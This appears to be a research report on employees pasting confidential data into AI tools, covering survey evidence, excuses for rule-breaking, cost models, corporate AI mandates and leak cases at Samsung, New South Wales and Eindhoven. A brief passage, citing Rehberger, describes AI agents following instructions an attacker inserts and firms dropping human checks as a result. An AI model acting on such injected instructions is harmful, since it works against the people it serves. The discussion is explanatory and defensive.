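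*Beyond PII* (2025) summarizes several newer studies that found similar misunderstandings among chatbot users in general. In one, users thought ChatGPT worked like a search engine and didn't know that models can memorize text. In another, few people used the privacy controls, and many had mistaken expectations about opting out of training and deleting data.

Ignorance of the risks probably isn't the main reason employees paste confidential data into AI tools. UpGuard expected employees who knew more to use unapproved tools less, but found the opposite. The 40% of employees who said they had received AI safety training used unapproved tools the most. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's head of research, concluded that training "increases" such use. The survey can't show that, because employers may train the people who use AI most, and some of the training may have taught staff how to get more out of the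 tools. Security leaders also told UpGuard that they use unapproved tools, though its press release gives the share as 68% in one place and 90% in another.

Other studies had similar findings. *Chat First, Worry Later* found a correlation of only 0.01 between knowledge and concern, and in the group without a policy, the better-informed people used ChatGPT slightly more often. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), which studied people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that those who knew a lot about data practices were not reliably more concerned or more likely to protect themselves. However much users knew, they could protect themselves only through the options the companies offered.

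Some evidence, however, suggests that lack of concern is part of the reason. In Microsoft's survey, only 32% of respondents were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data entered into consumer tools, though most had used such tools without approval. In Harmonic Security's records, legal staff accounted for the largest share of time on enterprise accounts but only 3.6% of personal-account use, while the "go to market" group, which includes marketing, accounted for 28.6%. Paterson suggests that lawyers know what a leak would mean and marketers are less concerned. This is plausible, but legal departments may have better approved tools, and the article does not give the size of each group.

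### Excuses for breaking a rule

Somebody can know a rule, agree with it and still break it. In 1957, the criminologists Sykes and Matza proposed that offenders mostly accept conventional norms but suspend them by justifying the offense before they commit it, which they called neutralization. Criminologists have found that such justifications are common among offenders but still debate whether they cause the offense, according to the summary of the theory in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).

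*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) applied the idea to security policies at work. In one of its scenarios, a manager called Pekka wants to analyze customer data while traveling. He copies a database that includes credit card numbers to an unencrypted USB drive, although the company forbids this and recently reprimanded somebody for it. Participants estimated how likely they were to do the same and rated how much they agreed with statements that excuse breaking a security policy. The last column of the table gives invented examples that apply each excuse to the salesperson's contract.

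| Excuse | Typical survey statement, shortened | Correlation with intending to break the rule | What the salesperson might think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | It is all right if it gets the job done | 0.66 | The customer needs this clause today |
| Defense of necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 | Legal won't reply before Monday |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My hard work makes up for it | 0.55 | I follow all the other rules |
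| Denial of injury | It is OK if no harm is done | 0.53 | Nobody will ever read it |
| Condemnation of the condemners | It is less wrong if the policy is too restrictive | 0.45 | Whoever wrote this never talks to customers |
| Denial of responsibility | It is OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 | Does the rule even cover drafts? |

Every excuse correlated more strongly with the intention to break the rule than did the threat of formal sanctions (−0.28) or informal ones, such as losing a manager's respect (−0.30). The excuses also correlated with each other, at between 0.50 and 0.77, so it is hard to tell from the survey which one matters most. People also reported their excuses and intentions in the same questionnaire. Someone who would copy the database anyway has a reason to agree that deadlines justify it, in which case the intention would produce the excuse. Siponen and Vance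 ran several checks for distortion from using a single questionnaire and found no serious problem, but those checks can't show whether the excuse or the intention came first.

This complicates the survey evidence on pressure. BlackFog asked whether unapproved tools are worth the risk to meet deadlines, which is nearly the same as the statement about tight deadlines above. The 60% who agreed may have been giving their justification for using the tools, not necessarily their reason for starting. The same problem applies to misperceived risk, because someone who wants to paste data has a motive to believe that "no harm is done."

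Siponen and Vance's scenarios predate chat assistants, but people easily find excuses when using AI too. Kim, Toyama and colleagues (*It's OK Because*, 2026) interviewed 20 students about using AI in academic writing and read their chat logs and assignments. They found more than 20 rationalizations, including that copying AI-generated text has no victim. An employee who pastes a contract can make the same excuse with more conviction, since usually nothing visible happens afterwards. Many employees can also easily deny responsibility because they don't know whether their employer allows AI tools.

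### What a paste costs the employee and the firm

A simple calculation shows why an employee might paste even with no excuse and no misunderstanding. All the numbers are illustrative.

Pasting the contract saves the salesperson time worth $30. For simplicity, that $30 is a gain both to her, because she finishes sooner, and to the firm, because it gets more work out of the day. She has a 1% chance of a $500 penalty, such as a lost bonus, which is an expected cost of $5, so pasting leaves her $25 better off on average. The firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance that the contract gets out and costs it $1 million, which is an expected cost of $100, so it loses $70 on average each time she pastes.

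| Chance of a $1 million loss | Firm's expected loss | Firm's net result per paste | Employee's net result per paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | −$70 | +$25 |
| 1 in 33,333 | $30 | $0 | +$25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | +$20 | +$25 |

The employee's column never changes because she counts only her own gains and losses. Telling her that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 can affect her decision only if she also cares about the firm's losses. At those odds, which are the true ones, the firm's expected loss is $100 and she gains $25, so she would stop pasting if she valued a dollar of the firm's money at more than a quarter of a dollar of her own. If she wrongly believed the odds were 1 in 100,000, she would paste even if she cared about the firm's money as much as her own.

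Training can change the behavior of conscientious employees who underestimate the risk, but not of indifferent ones, who gain nothing from the information. To make an indifferent employee's expected penalty match the firm's expected loss of $100, the firm would have to raise the penalty to $10,000 or the chance of punishment to 20%.

A 1% chance of a penalty per paste is compatible with PagerDuty's survey, in which 48% of rule-breakers reported formal consequences. That figure is doubtful, but even if it is right, someone who pastes 65 times at those odds has about a 48% chance of at least one penalty. The chance of a penalty also differs between people. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives thought that speed trumps privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. Executives may be under more pressure, or may expect that nobody will discipline them.

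Misperception can also make a rule too strict. If the true odds are 1 in 100,000, the firm gains $20 from each paste, but a manager who believes the odds are 1 in 10,000 will ban the practice. With 50,000 such pastes a year, full compliance with the ban would cost the firm $1 million annually. A manager could overestimate the odds this way by wrongly believing that everything typed into an assistant trains the model.

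### Whether staff judge the risk correctly

Employees may be right that most pastes do no harm. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) argued more generally that ordinary internet users are rational to reject security advice, because following it takes everyone effort every day while attacks harm few people. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. Averaged over all users, that is about one second per user per day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does. Users also have a limited "effort budget", so they have no room for new advice unless they drop some of the old.

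Herley applied the same calculation to PayPal, which had about $8.8 million of fraud a year and 70 million active users. That comes to less than 13 cents per user, or about a minute of work at the minimum wage. Banks covered most such losses anyway, so a customer who ignored password advice saved time and risked little of her own money.

The salesperson is in much the same position. She bears the effort of following the rule, while her employer would bear the loss from a leak. She may also know better than the security department which documents matter, since a rule that treats a summer party invitation like a price list must be wrong about one of them. By the figures in the example, pasting the invitation benefits both her and her employer, with no loss to either.

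The comparison fails because the losses differ in size. Herley could use averages because fraud consisted of many small losses that somebody had added up and a bank could refund. No bank can refund a firm whose other customers have seen a secret discount. When one paste in 10,000 accounts for nearly all of the expected loss, an employee learns nothing useful from the other 9,999, yet each one feels like proof that pasting is safe.

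Suppose she pastes once a week, or about 50 times a year. If each paste has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss, she would expect to cause one in 200 years. At 1 in 100,000, she would expect one in 2,000 years. Her experience would look the same in both cases, though the firm should stop her only in the first. She might never learn about a loss she caused, because a rival that had seen the discount would have no reason to say how it found out.

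The firm is better placed than she is to learn the odds. If 1,000 employees paste as often as she does, it should expect five losses a year at the higher odds and one every two years at the lower. The chance of a year without any losses would be less than 1% in the first case and about 60% in the second. But the firm can tell which odds are closer only if it notices its losses and can trace them to a prompt, and many companies lack the records to do that. Herley complained in 2009 that nobody had good data on how often attacks happened or how much they cost, and firms that set rules on pasting today are mostly guessing at both.

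## Why managers and security teams allow it

Companies that set rules on pasting data into AI tools are mostly guessing at the odds of a loss, and several pressures push them toward leniency. Executives order staff to use more AI, and security teams can't review new tools as fast as they appear. Customers and partners bear part of the damage when something leaks. Each month without a known leak also makes the current practice look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

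### Orders to use AI

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, e-mailed all staff that "reflexive AI usage" was now a baseline expectation (Shopify, *Reflexive AI usage*, 2025). In performance reviews, managers and colleagues would answer questions about each person's AI use, and teams that wanted more people would first have to explain why AI couldn't do the work. Lütke listed the tools available to staff but didn't say which data they could enter.

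*Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) describes similar policies at Accenture, KPMG, Meta and Amazon's home-security business, Ring. The details for Amazon come from a Financial Times investigation, which Retail Systems summarizes in *Amazon employees ‘inflate AI usage’ numbers with unnecessary tasks*.

| Company | What it asks of staff | How it checks |
|---|---|---|
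| Shopify | Everyone uses AI, including executives | Questions in performance and peer reviews |
| KPMG | Everyone brings AI into their work | 2026 performance reviews; usage data from tools such as Copilot |
| Ring | Staff explain how they use AI when they apply for promotion | The application itself |
| Meta | Staff show "AI-driven impact" from 2026 | Performance reviews |
| Accenture | Associate directors and senior managers use its AI tools regularly | Weekly log-ins, which count toward promotion |
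| Amazon | More than 80% of developers use AI each week | Internal leaderboards, which Amazon said would not affect evaluations |

Milder requirements are common too. AI Resume Builder, which makes software for job seekers, surveyed 1,295 companies in September 2025 and found that 58% required at least some employees to use AI, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026).

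A mandate to use AI does not by itself loosen security controls, and it may reduce shadow AI. An Accenture manager gets no credit toward promotion for using a private ChatGPT account, because the company counts log-ins to its own tools. But a mandate also discourages caution. A salesperson who isn't sure whether a customer's contract may go into the approved assistant now has a reason to paste it in and no obvious reason to ask first.

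Usage targets can also create risk without any benefit. Amazon measured use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and some staff told the Financial Times that colleagues were inflating their counts by using MeshClaw to automate pointless tasks. MeshClaw is an internal tool for building agents that can sort e-mail, work in Slack and start software deployments. An agent that sorts e-mail is exposed to prompt injection whether or not the task is useful. Several employees were worried about the security of agents that act on a user's behalf.

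*'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 colleagues by token use. Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. Nobody can check that much text for confidential material in a month. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that companies "get the behavior that you create the incentive for."

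### What happened to security review

At Shopify, senior leaders agreed that lawyers and security staff should look for ways to approve AI tools. First Round's *From Memo to Movement* quotes the head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, on how he raised GitHub Copilot with the legal team in late 2021: "we're likely going to do this. How can we do it safely?" That reverses the usual order, in which a company researches a supplier before deciding to use it. But the lawyers could still set conditions, and Shopify sends staff requests to many AI models through a single internal proxy, a point of control that many companies lack.

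Shopify takes a greater risk by connecting its AI tools to its internal systems. Thawar said this makes "every single piece of data inside the company" available. The danger depends on whether each employee's assistant can reach only the data that employee could already open. Even with that limit, an assistant can find in seconds a forgotten file that its user would never have looked for.

The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, loosened review in its AI strategy of January 9, 2026. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists testing, certification and the authorization to operate among the strategy's possible "blockers". The authorization to operate is the security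 approval a system needs before it runs on the department's networks. The strategy also favors vendors who can deliver new models within 30 days of public release. Officials who refuse to release data to a cleared user must justify the refusal within seven days, and the briefing mentions no matching duty to justify a release.

Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this in a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, saying the department would treat barriers to data sharing, authorization and testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". That is a serious argument, since a military that gets a useful tool a year late may lose people as a result. A board that weighed the harm from delay against the harm from a leak could make good decisions. However, the measurements that the strategy requires for its main projects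 are of deployment speed.

The same strategy gives about three million military and civilian staff approved access to leading models through a site called GenAI.mil. One branch, the Space Force, had banned the use of such models in 2023. Staff with an approved tool have less reason to open a private account, so the department may be reducing the risk from private accounts while increasing another.

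At Amazon, staff seem to have adopted AI tools before the company had settled on safeguards, though Amazon disputes much of the reporting. The Financial Times blamed AI for an interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon replied that the cause was misconfigured access permissions, which could happen with any tool. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on.

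In March 2026 Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for the meeting listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The headline refers to an internal e-mail, but Amazon denied that any such sign-off rule existed. It also told Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. No data leaked in these outages, so they provide little evidence about the risks of pasting contracts into AI tools. The note is still evidence that engineers at a very capable technology company were using AI in ways its own safeguards didn't yet cover.

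### Managers who break the rule themselves

In TrustedTech's survey, senior leaders were about twice as likely as junior staff to use unapproved AI tools. Most respondents said they understood the risks, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, and Lagonsin reports that 51% of UK senior leaders were concerned about their employees' use of such tools, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the leaders' own use.

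A sales manager who rewrites her own proposals in a private AI account is badly placed to discipline a salesperson for doing the same, and she knows from experience how useful it is. This probably makes managers more tolerant, but the surveys don't measure enforcement. Senior people may also use more unapproved tools because they can ignore IT more easily.

### More tools than a team can review

Suppose a company's security team can review ten tools a month and staff ask for fifteen. After a year the backlog is 60 requests, and an employee who asks that day will wait six months. She is unlikely to hold off using the tool for that long. If the team also rechecks each approved tool once a year, rechecking the 120 tools from the first year will take up all of the second, leaving no time for new requests.

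AI makes rechecking suppliers more important, because they keep adding AI features that the original review didn't cover. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) opens with cybersecurity consultant Colin Coghill asking how he can manage risk when "EVERY SINGLE VENDOR is throwing our private data into AI models". A security team that wants to refuse these features may have to replace its payroll or e-mail system.

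The evidence on capacity is weaker than the evidence on mandates because it is mostly opinion. More than a third of BlackFog's respondents said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it, but that figure doesn't measure how many reviews they do or how long each one takes.

Security chiefs speak more openly about their fear that employees will bypass them. Goldman (2025) interviewed several for *Everyone’s using AI at work. Here’s how companies can keep data safe*. Brooke Johnson, who runs security and human resources at the software company Ivanti, said that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it from management completely. She argued that a ban only makes them better at hiding it. Jacob DePriest, security chief at the password manager 1Password, said the wording of his company's AI policy had made many employees too cautious, and that security chiefs can't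 focus only on security. Harish Peri of Okta, which sells sign-on software, told CIO Dive that banning personal AI tools can increase their use. All three companies sell products that help customers allow AI under supervision, so their executives have a commercial reason to dislike bans, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

Security chiefs who approve a tool because "people will use it anyway" are assuming that enough employees would defy a ban, and few companies have measured how many would. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 300 would keep using personal accounts after a ban. If the company approves an enterprise assistant instead, 800 people use it and 50 still use personal accounts. Approval moves 250 people off personal accounts, so it reduces the total risk only if an approved account carries less than about 31% of the risk of a personal one (250 / 800). If only 100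 people would have defied the ban, approval moves just 50 people, and an approved account has to carry less than about 6% of the risk (50 / 800).

### Losses that fall on someone else

The salesperson pastes the contract partly because her employer, the manufacturer, would bear most of the loss from a leak. The manufacturer is in a similar position toward its customer. If the discount in the contract gets out, the customer may lose its price advantage over competitors, and the manufacturer won't pay for that unless the customer can trace the leak and prove its source.

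Computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore made the general version of this argument in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), writing that systems tend to fail when the people who guard them do not suffer from the failure. Their best-known example is fraud at cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. British banks nevertheless spent more on security than American banks and had more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to carelessness among British bank staff, who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

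How much a company should spend on security depends on which losses it counts. In 2002 the accounting professors Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in which a firm chooses its security budget to minimize its spending plus the loss it still expects. Each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before, so the firm stops when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of functions linking spending to the probability of a breach, they proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

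Suppose the manufacturer expects to lose $1 million a year from leaks if it does nothing, and every $250,000 it spends halves the remaining loss. This pattern belongs to the second of Gordon and Loeb's families. If E is the expected loss without spending and h is the cost of halving it, the best budget is (h / ln 2) × ln(E × ln 2 / h), or zero if that is negative. Here the best budget is about $368,000, almost exactly at the 37% limit, and the firm should tolerate the remaining $361,000 in expected yearly losses.

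| Cost of halving the loss | Best budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $190,000 | $72,000 |
| $250,000 | $368,000 | $361,000 |
| $500,000 | $236,000 | $721,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The 37% is an upper limit, and the best budget is often far below it. A firm needs little protection when it is cheap, and does best to buy none when it is very expensive. A manager who leaves a risk alone may therefore be acting sensibly, even if the risk is large.

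Now suppose that half of the $1 million would fall on the manufacturer's customers. If each $250,000 of spending halves the expected loss, a manufacturer that counts only its own $500,000 would spend about $118,000, less than a third of the earlier budget. The total expected loss would rise from $361,000 to $721,000, and customers would bear half of it. If the manufacturer's own share fell below about $361,000, it would spend nothing. The manufacturer has judged the odds correctly, so better information about the risk would not change its budget.

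The 37% ceiling can be too low even if the firm counts every loss. It assumes that the first dollar spent is the most useful, but some controls do almost nothing until they are nearly complete. For example, a firm with an expected loss of $1 million might be able to remove the whole risk with $600,000 of software that blocks pasting. If half of that software would only push staff to a second browser, the firm should spend the full $600,000, or 60% of the expected loss. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's general assumptions but requires a budget of up to 50% of the expected loss, and showed that slightly looser assumptions allow budgets close to 100%. The model also assumes that the firm cares only about average results, so a company that one leak could bankrupt should spend more than the model's optimal amount.

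For AI tools, E is the hardest part to estimate. A company with no record of what its staff paste into them has no basis for the $1 million, so it can defend almost any budget by choosing a suitable figure.

### Shortcuts that seem to work

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Wright (2025), in *Normalization of Deviance*, notes that NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite knowing about the problem with the rings. Engineers had found damage as early as the second flight, in 1981, when they inspected the recovered boosters. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because officials treated each safe flight as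 a reason to lower the standard.

After studying the records for years, the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the pattern "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. Each time they saw unexpected damage, they analyzed it, found a reason it was tolerable, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then compared the next, slightly worse damage with the new baseline instead of the original design, which allowed no damage.

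The space shuttle program's early successes were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on every flight, NASA would have had a better than one in three chance of completing the first 24 safely.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products. Rehberger argued that vendors and their customers treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker can insert instructions. They let that output trigger consequential actions, and because this usually goes well, they drop human checks over time. In his words, organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

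His essay is about agents, and it fits them better than it fits pasted contracts. An agent that does something odd leaves a trace that somebody could take seriously, much as the engineers could examine a scorched ring. Pasting a contract usually produces no warning, so a company whose staff do it every day typically has no danger signal to explain away. Vaughan's account is a useful test where there are signals. Sensors at CISA raised several alerts about the acting director's uploads, and the agency could have investigated them or decided that such alerts were normal.

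### Accepted risk or drift

Managers who loosen controls can argue that they know the risk and that AI is worth it. Security professionals call this risk acceptance, which means living with a known risk instead of reducing it. It is a legitimate option and, by Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, sometimes the best one. After a leak, the strength of this defense depends on whether the gains were real and whether anyone weighed them against the risk.

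The gains look largest in programming. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive, according to Roytburg. Clare Liguori, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud business, had felt only a 10–20% improvement from earlier coding assistants, but Amazon's pilots with agents that write nearly all the code had a median gain of 4.5 times, according to AI Engineer (2026). Both companies have invested heavily in AI, and they chose which engineers and projects to talk about.

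Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*. Most reported gains in speed and quality, but most of their organizations had no objective measure of either. More organizations provided the tools than provided training or clear policies. The paper also describes two earlier experiments. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster, while in the other AI slowed experienced developers down. Today's tools are much better than the ones in either experiment.

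Across whole companies, the gains had hardly appeared by early 2026. *‘If you want to get promoted, you’ve got to do the things’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that about 90% of 6,000 executives in a National Bureau of Economic Research study saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives who used AI did so for only about an hour and a half a week. Even someone who works twice as fast during that time saves less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Some programmers can therefore gain a lot while the average firm gains very little, and a manager can't assume that a sales department will see the programmers' gains.

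Skipping a security review gains a firm only the benefit of using the AI tool during the time the review would have taken. Suppose an assistant makes 100 salespeople 10% more productive, and each costs the firm $2,000 a week. The gain is $20,000 a week. A two-week review would cost the firm $40,000 in delayed gains, which is cheap if it prevents one serious leak in the next decade. A six-month wait would cost $520,000, and a manager who skips the queue to avoid that cost has a decent argument. But the same money would also pay for more reviewers, so a firm that believes in these gains should hire some.

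A company can accept a risk only on its own behalf. The customer whose discount is in the contract hasn't agreed to the risk, and the manufacturer may have promised not to take it. A manager can therefore make a careful decision that is right for the firm but wrongs the customer.

The easiest way to tell a reasoned decision from drift is to look at what the company wrote down and when.

| Record | Reasoned decision | Drift |
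|---|---|---|
| Date | Before staff start using the tool | After an incident, or never |
| Owner | A named person with authority over the data | Nobody in particular |
| Estimate | Gains and losses, including customers' losses | Number of users or tokens |
| Limits | Named data, users and account types | "Use AI responsibly" |
| End | An expiry date and events that would end it sooner | Renewal by default |
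| Refusals | The company turned down or changed some requests | The company approved everything |

Few companies publish such records, but some cases offer partial evidence. Accenture began counting AI use in promotions three years after introducing the tools, and it exempted staff in 12 European countries and those on US federal contracts. Somebody evidently considered where the policy could cause trouble, though perhaps they were thinking more about labor law than data. CISA's exception reportedly had a time limit, which counts in its favor, but the agency hasn't published what data the exception covered.

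Amazon recorded missing safeguards in a briefing note only after several outages, which looks more like drift than a deliberate decision, although recording such a problem is also how a company begins to correct it. The minutes of the Department of War's Barrier Removal Board would show whether the board accepts risk deliberately. The board is doing so if the minutes list each waived requirement, who waived it and what loss that person expected, but it isn't weighing the risk at all if they record only how quickly each system went into use.

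## Leaks from pasted text, uploaded files and shared chats

Few companies write down what they expect to lose when they allow an AI tool, but in a handful of cases reporters or officials have established what staff entered. Usually an employee pasted text or uploaded a file, and nobody has found evidence that the material went further than the vendor. In a smaller group of cases, a software fault or a product's design let strangers read other people's chats.

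Privacy officials in Australia and the Netherlands call an upload to an unapproved AI assistant a data breach even when no attacker is involved, so their breach notices and statistics include leaks to AI vendors.

### Samsung's chip engineers

In March 2023 Samsung's chip division, Device Solutions, began letting its engineers use ChatGPT. Within 20 days it had recorded three cases of staff entering confidential company information. Economist Korea, a business magazine unrelated to London's The Economist, reported this on March 30. Proteus-Cyber's *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* gives an English version of the story. Tom's Hardware also summarized it, but credited it only to "Economist".

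In one of three cases at Samsung, an engineer submitted the source code of an in-house program to get help with an error. Across the three cases, staff entered material about measuring factory equipment, data on yields and defects, and notes from internal meetings. Yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, so a competitor who knew it could estimate what each chip costs Samsung to make.

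OpenAI is the only known recipient of the secrets. A model is unlikely to reproduce text that one person submitted once, although the magazine warned that the secrets could reach other people because OpenAI trained on users' questions.

The division first responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes. In the most common encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Korean syllable three, so a prompt could hold roughly 170 English words or 340 Korean syllables. Pasting a 3,000-word contract would take about 18 prompts, which is tedious enough to put most people off. But the limit doesn't protect short secrets, because a yield figure or a customer's discount fits easily into 50 bytes.

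About a month later, Samsung banned generative AI tools at one of its biggest divisions, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023). Samsung worried that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve and delete, and might reach other users. Employees who broke the rules risked dismissal, according to Fortune (2023). In Samsung's April survey, 65% of respondents thought AI services posed a security risk, The Japan Times (2023) reported. Many staff had probably heard about the leaks by then, so the survey can't show what the engineers believed when they pasted data into ChatGPT.

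Samsung's ban may not have applied to the chip engineers whose leaks it is often described as a response to. Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* that it covered the Device eXperience division, which makes phones and home appliances. Jo (2023) described in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* a ban on company-owned computers, tablets and phones, apparently for employees in general. Both could be right if Samsung extended the ban within a few days.

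The reports also give different dates for the leaks. Samsung's memo dated the upload of source code to April, but Economist Korea published its story in March. Either the memo was imprecise or an engineer uploaded more code after the story came out.

The magazine and the memo are therefore separate evidence that source code was uploaded. The 20 days, the byte limit and the details about yields come only from the magazine. Jo also counted three cases, but may have taken the number from the magazine. Samsung declined to comment, and nobody outside the company knows how valuable the code was.

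Samsung later lifted the ban. *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (Song, June 2026) reported that Samsung and its rival SK Hynix were moving to adopt outside AI tools. Samsung had set up an AI unit and was trying to find staff to manage security. The industry was still worried about leaks of design and process information, much the same material as in the 2023 uploads. More than three years after those uploads, there is no public evidence that they harmed Samsung.

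### Flood victims' data in New South Wales

Between March 12 and 15, 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' data to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorized. After the 2022 floods in the north of the state, the applicants had applied to the agency to have their flood-prone homes bought, or for help rebuilding or raising them.

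The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it contained names, contact details, dates of birth, health information and some comments on applicants' finances. It did not contain bank details, passport numbers, driver's license numbers or tax file numbers.

The public learned of the upload more than six months later, on a public holiday, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The agency first said the file might affect up to 3,000 people. Outside forensic analysts later confirmed that it affected 2,031 people, with about six spreadsheet rows for each person.

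The NSW Reconstruction Authority's notice doesn't explain how or when the agency found the upload. The agency may have taken months to notice it, which would be a failure of monitoring, or it may have noticed quickly and then spent months working out who was in the file, which would be a failure to warn people promptly. In its first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the agency acknowledged that notification had taken time. It also commissioned an independent review of how it had identified and managed the breach. It has published only a summary of the review, which calls for clearer decision-making, better training and more regular checks of security controls.

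The agency says it has no evidence that a third party has accessed the data. It must mean a third party other than OpenAI, which received the file and which the agency calls a third party elsewhere in the notice. The agency bases its statement on a state cybersecurity team's search for the data on the internet and the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines don't reach). Such a search can find a copy that someone has posted, but not one stored in a ChatGPT account or used privately by a fraudster.

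In a March 2026 entry in a register of breaches likely to cause someone serious harm, the NSW Reconstruction Authority gave the time for which the information was available as "Ongoing". Yet the agency tells applicants that it believes the risk of misuse is low. Both assessments can be true if misuse is unlikely but would cause serious harm, although applicants would have to work that out themselves.

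The agency has since started blocking uploads of personal information to AI tools. It has also limited manual downloads from its main systems, including its grant management software, because a list of 12,000 rows must be exported before anyone can upload it. No applicant is known to have suffered fraud because of the upload. The harm so far is the worry it caused people who had already lost or nearly lost their homes, and the time they must spend watching for scams.

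### Eindhoven and other Dutch cases

On October 23, 2025, the Dutch city of Eindhoven reported a leak to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The city had analyzed 30 days of activity and found that employees had uploaded many files with personal data to public AI websites. Lintermans, whose company sells AI training, writes in *Privacy and LLMs* that the files included CVs, internal reports and records under the Youth Act, under which municipalities arrange care for children and families. Most came from the city's social services.

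The city blocked public AI websites only after the discovery, so staff could reach them before then even if written rules prohibited it. It now allows only Microsoft Copilot, in its own secured environment, and has tightened its monitoring. It also asked OpenAI to delete the files. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so, and a city has little power to make OpenAI delete files if its staff used consumer accounts. *AI in the Workplace*, a law firm's article (Westhoeve, 2026), attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

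Eindhoven could not determine how much its staff had uploaded before the 30 days, and could not notify the affected people individually. In New South Wales, analysts could name every person in the one file that a worker uploaded. The Eindhoven leak may well have affected more people, since many employees uploaded many files over an unknown period, but no figure exists. Poor records can therefore make a reported leak look smaller than it was.

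The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already warned in *Caution* (2024) that it had recently received several reports of employees entering patients' or customers' personal data into chatbots. The law firm Alston & Bird summarizes two of them. In one, an employee of a medical practice entered patients' medical data against the employer's instructions. In the other, a telecom employee entered a file that included customers' addresses. In the authority's view, the leak occurs when the chatbot's vendor can access the data without authorization, even if no one else sees it.

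In February, NL Times (2026) reported criticism of a professor in Eindhoven who had sent student data to OpenAI through a tool he had developed. Unlike in the city's case, software passed the data on, rather than a person at a chat window. People whose data goes into such a tool may have no way of telling that an outside AI company receives it.

### Chats that strangers could read

In all of these cases the employee sent data to a vendor, and the vendor is the only known recipient. In other cases, strangers have read chats through share links, a software fault and an unprotected database.

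Suppose the salesperson wants her manager to see the friendlier clause that ChatGPT wrote. She clicks "Share", and the vendor creates a web page with a copy of the conversation, including the contract she pasted. Anyone with the link can read it. Search engines find pages by following links, and they may list this one unless the vendor has marked it to be left out. Someone searching for the customer's name could then find the contract.

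In 2025, shared conversations from both ChatGPT and Grok, the chat assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, were exposed to search engines. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that people found ChatGPT conversations in Google and other search engines. Users had to tick an option in ChatGPT's sharing window to make a chat discoverable, and OpenAI removed that option after the discovery. Grok had no such option, and sharing a conversation was enough to expose it to search engines. It is unknown how many of the listed chats contained an employer's confidential material.

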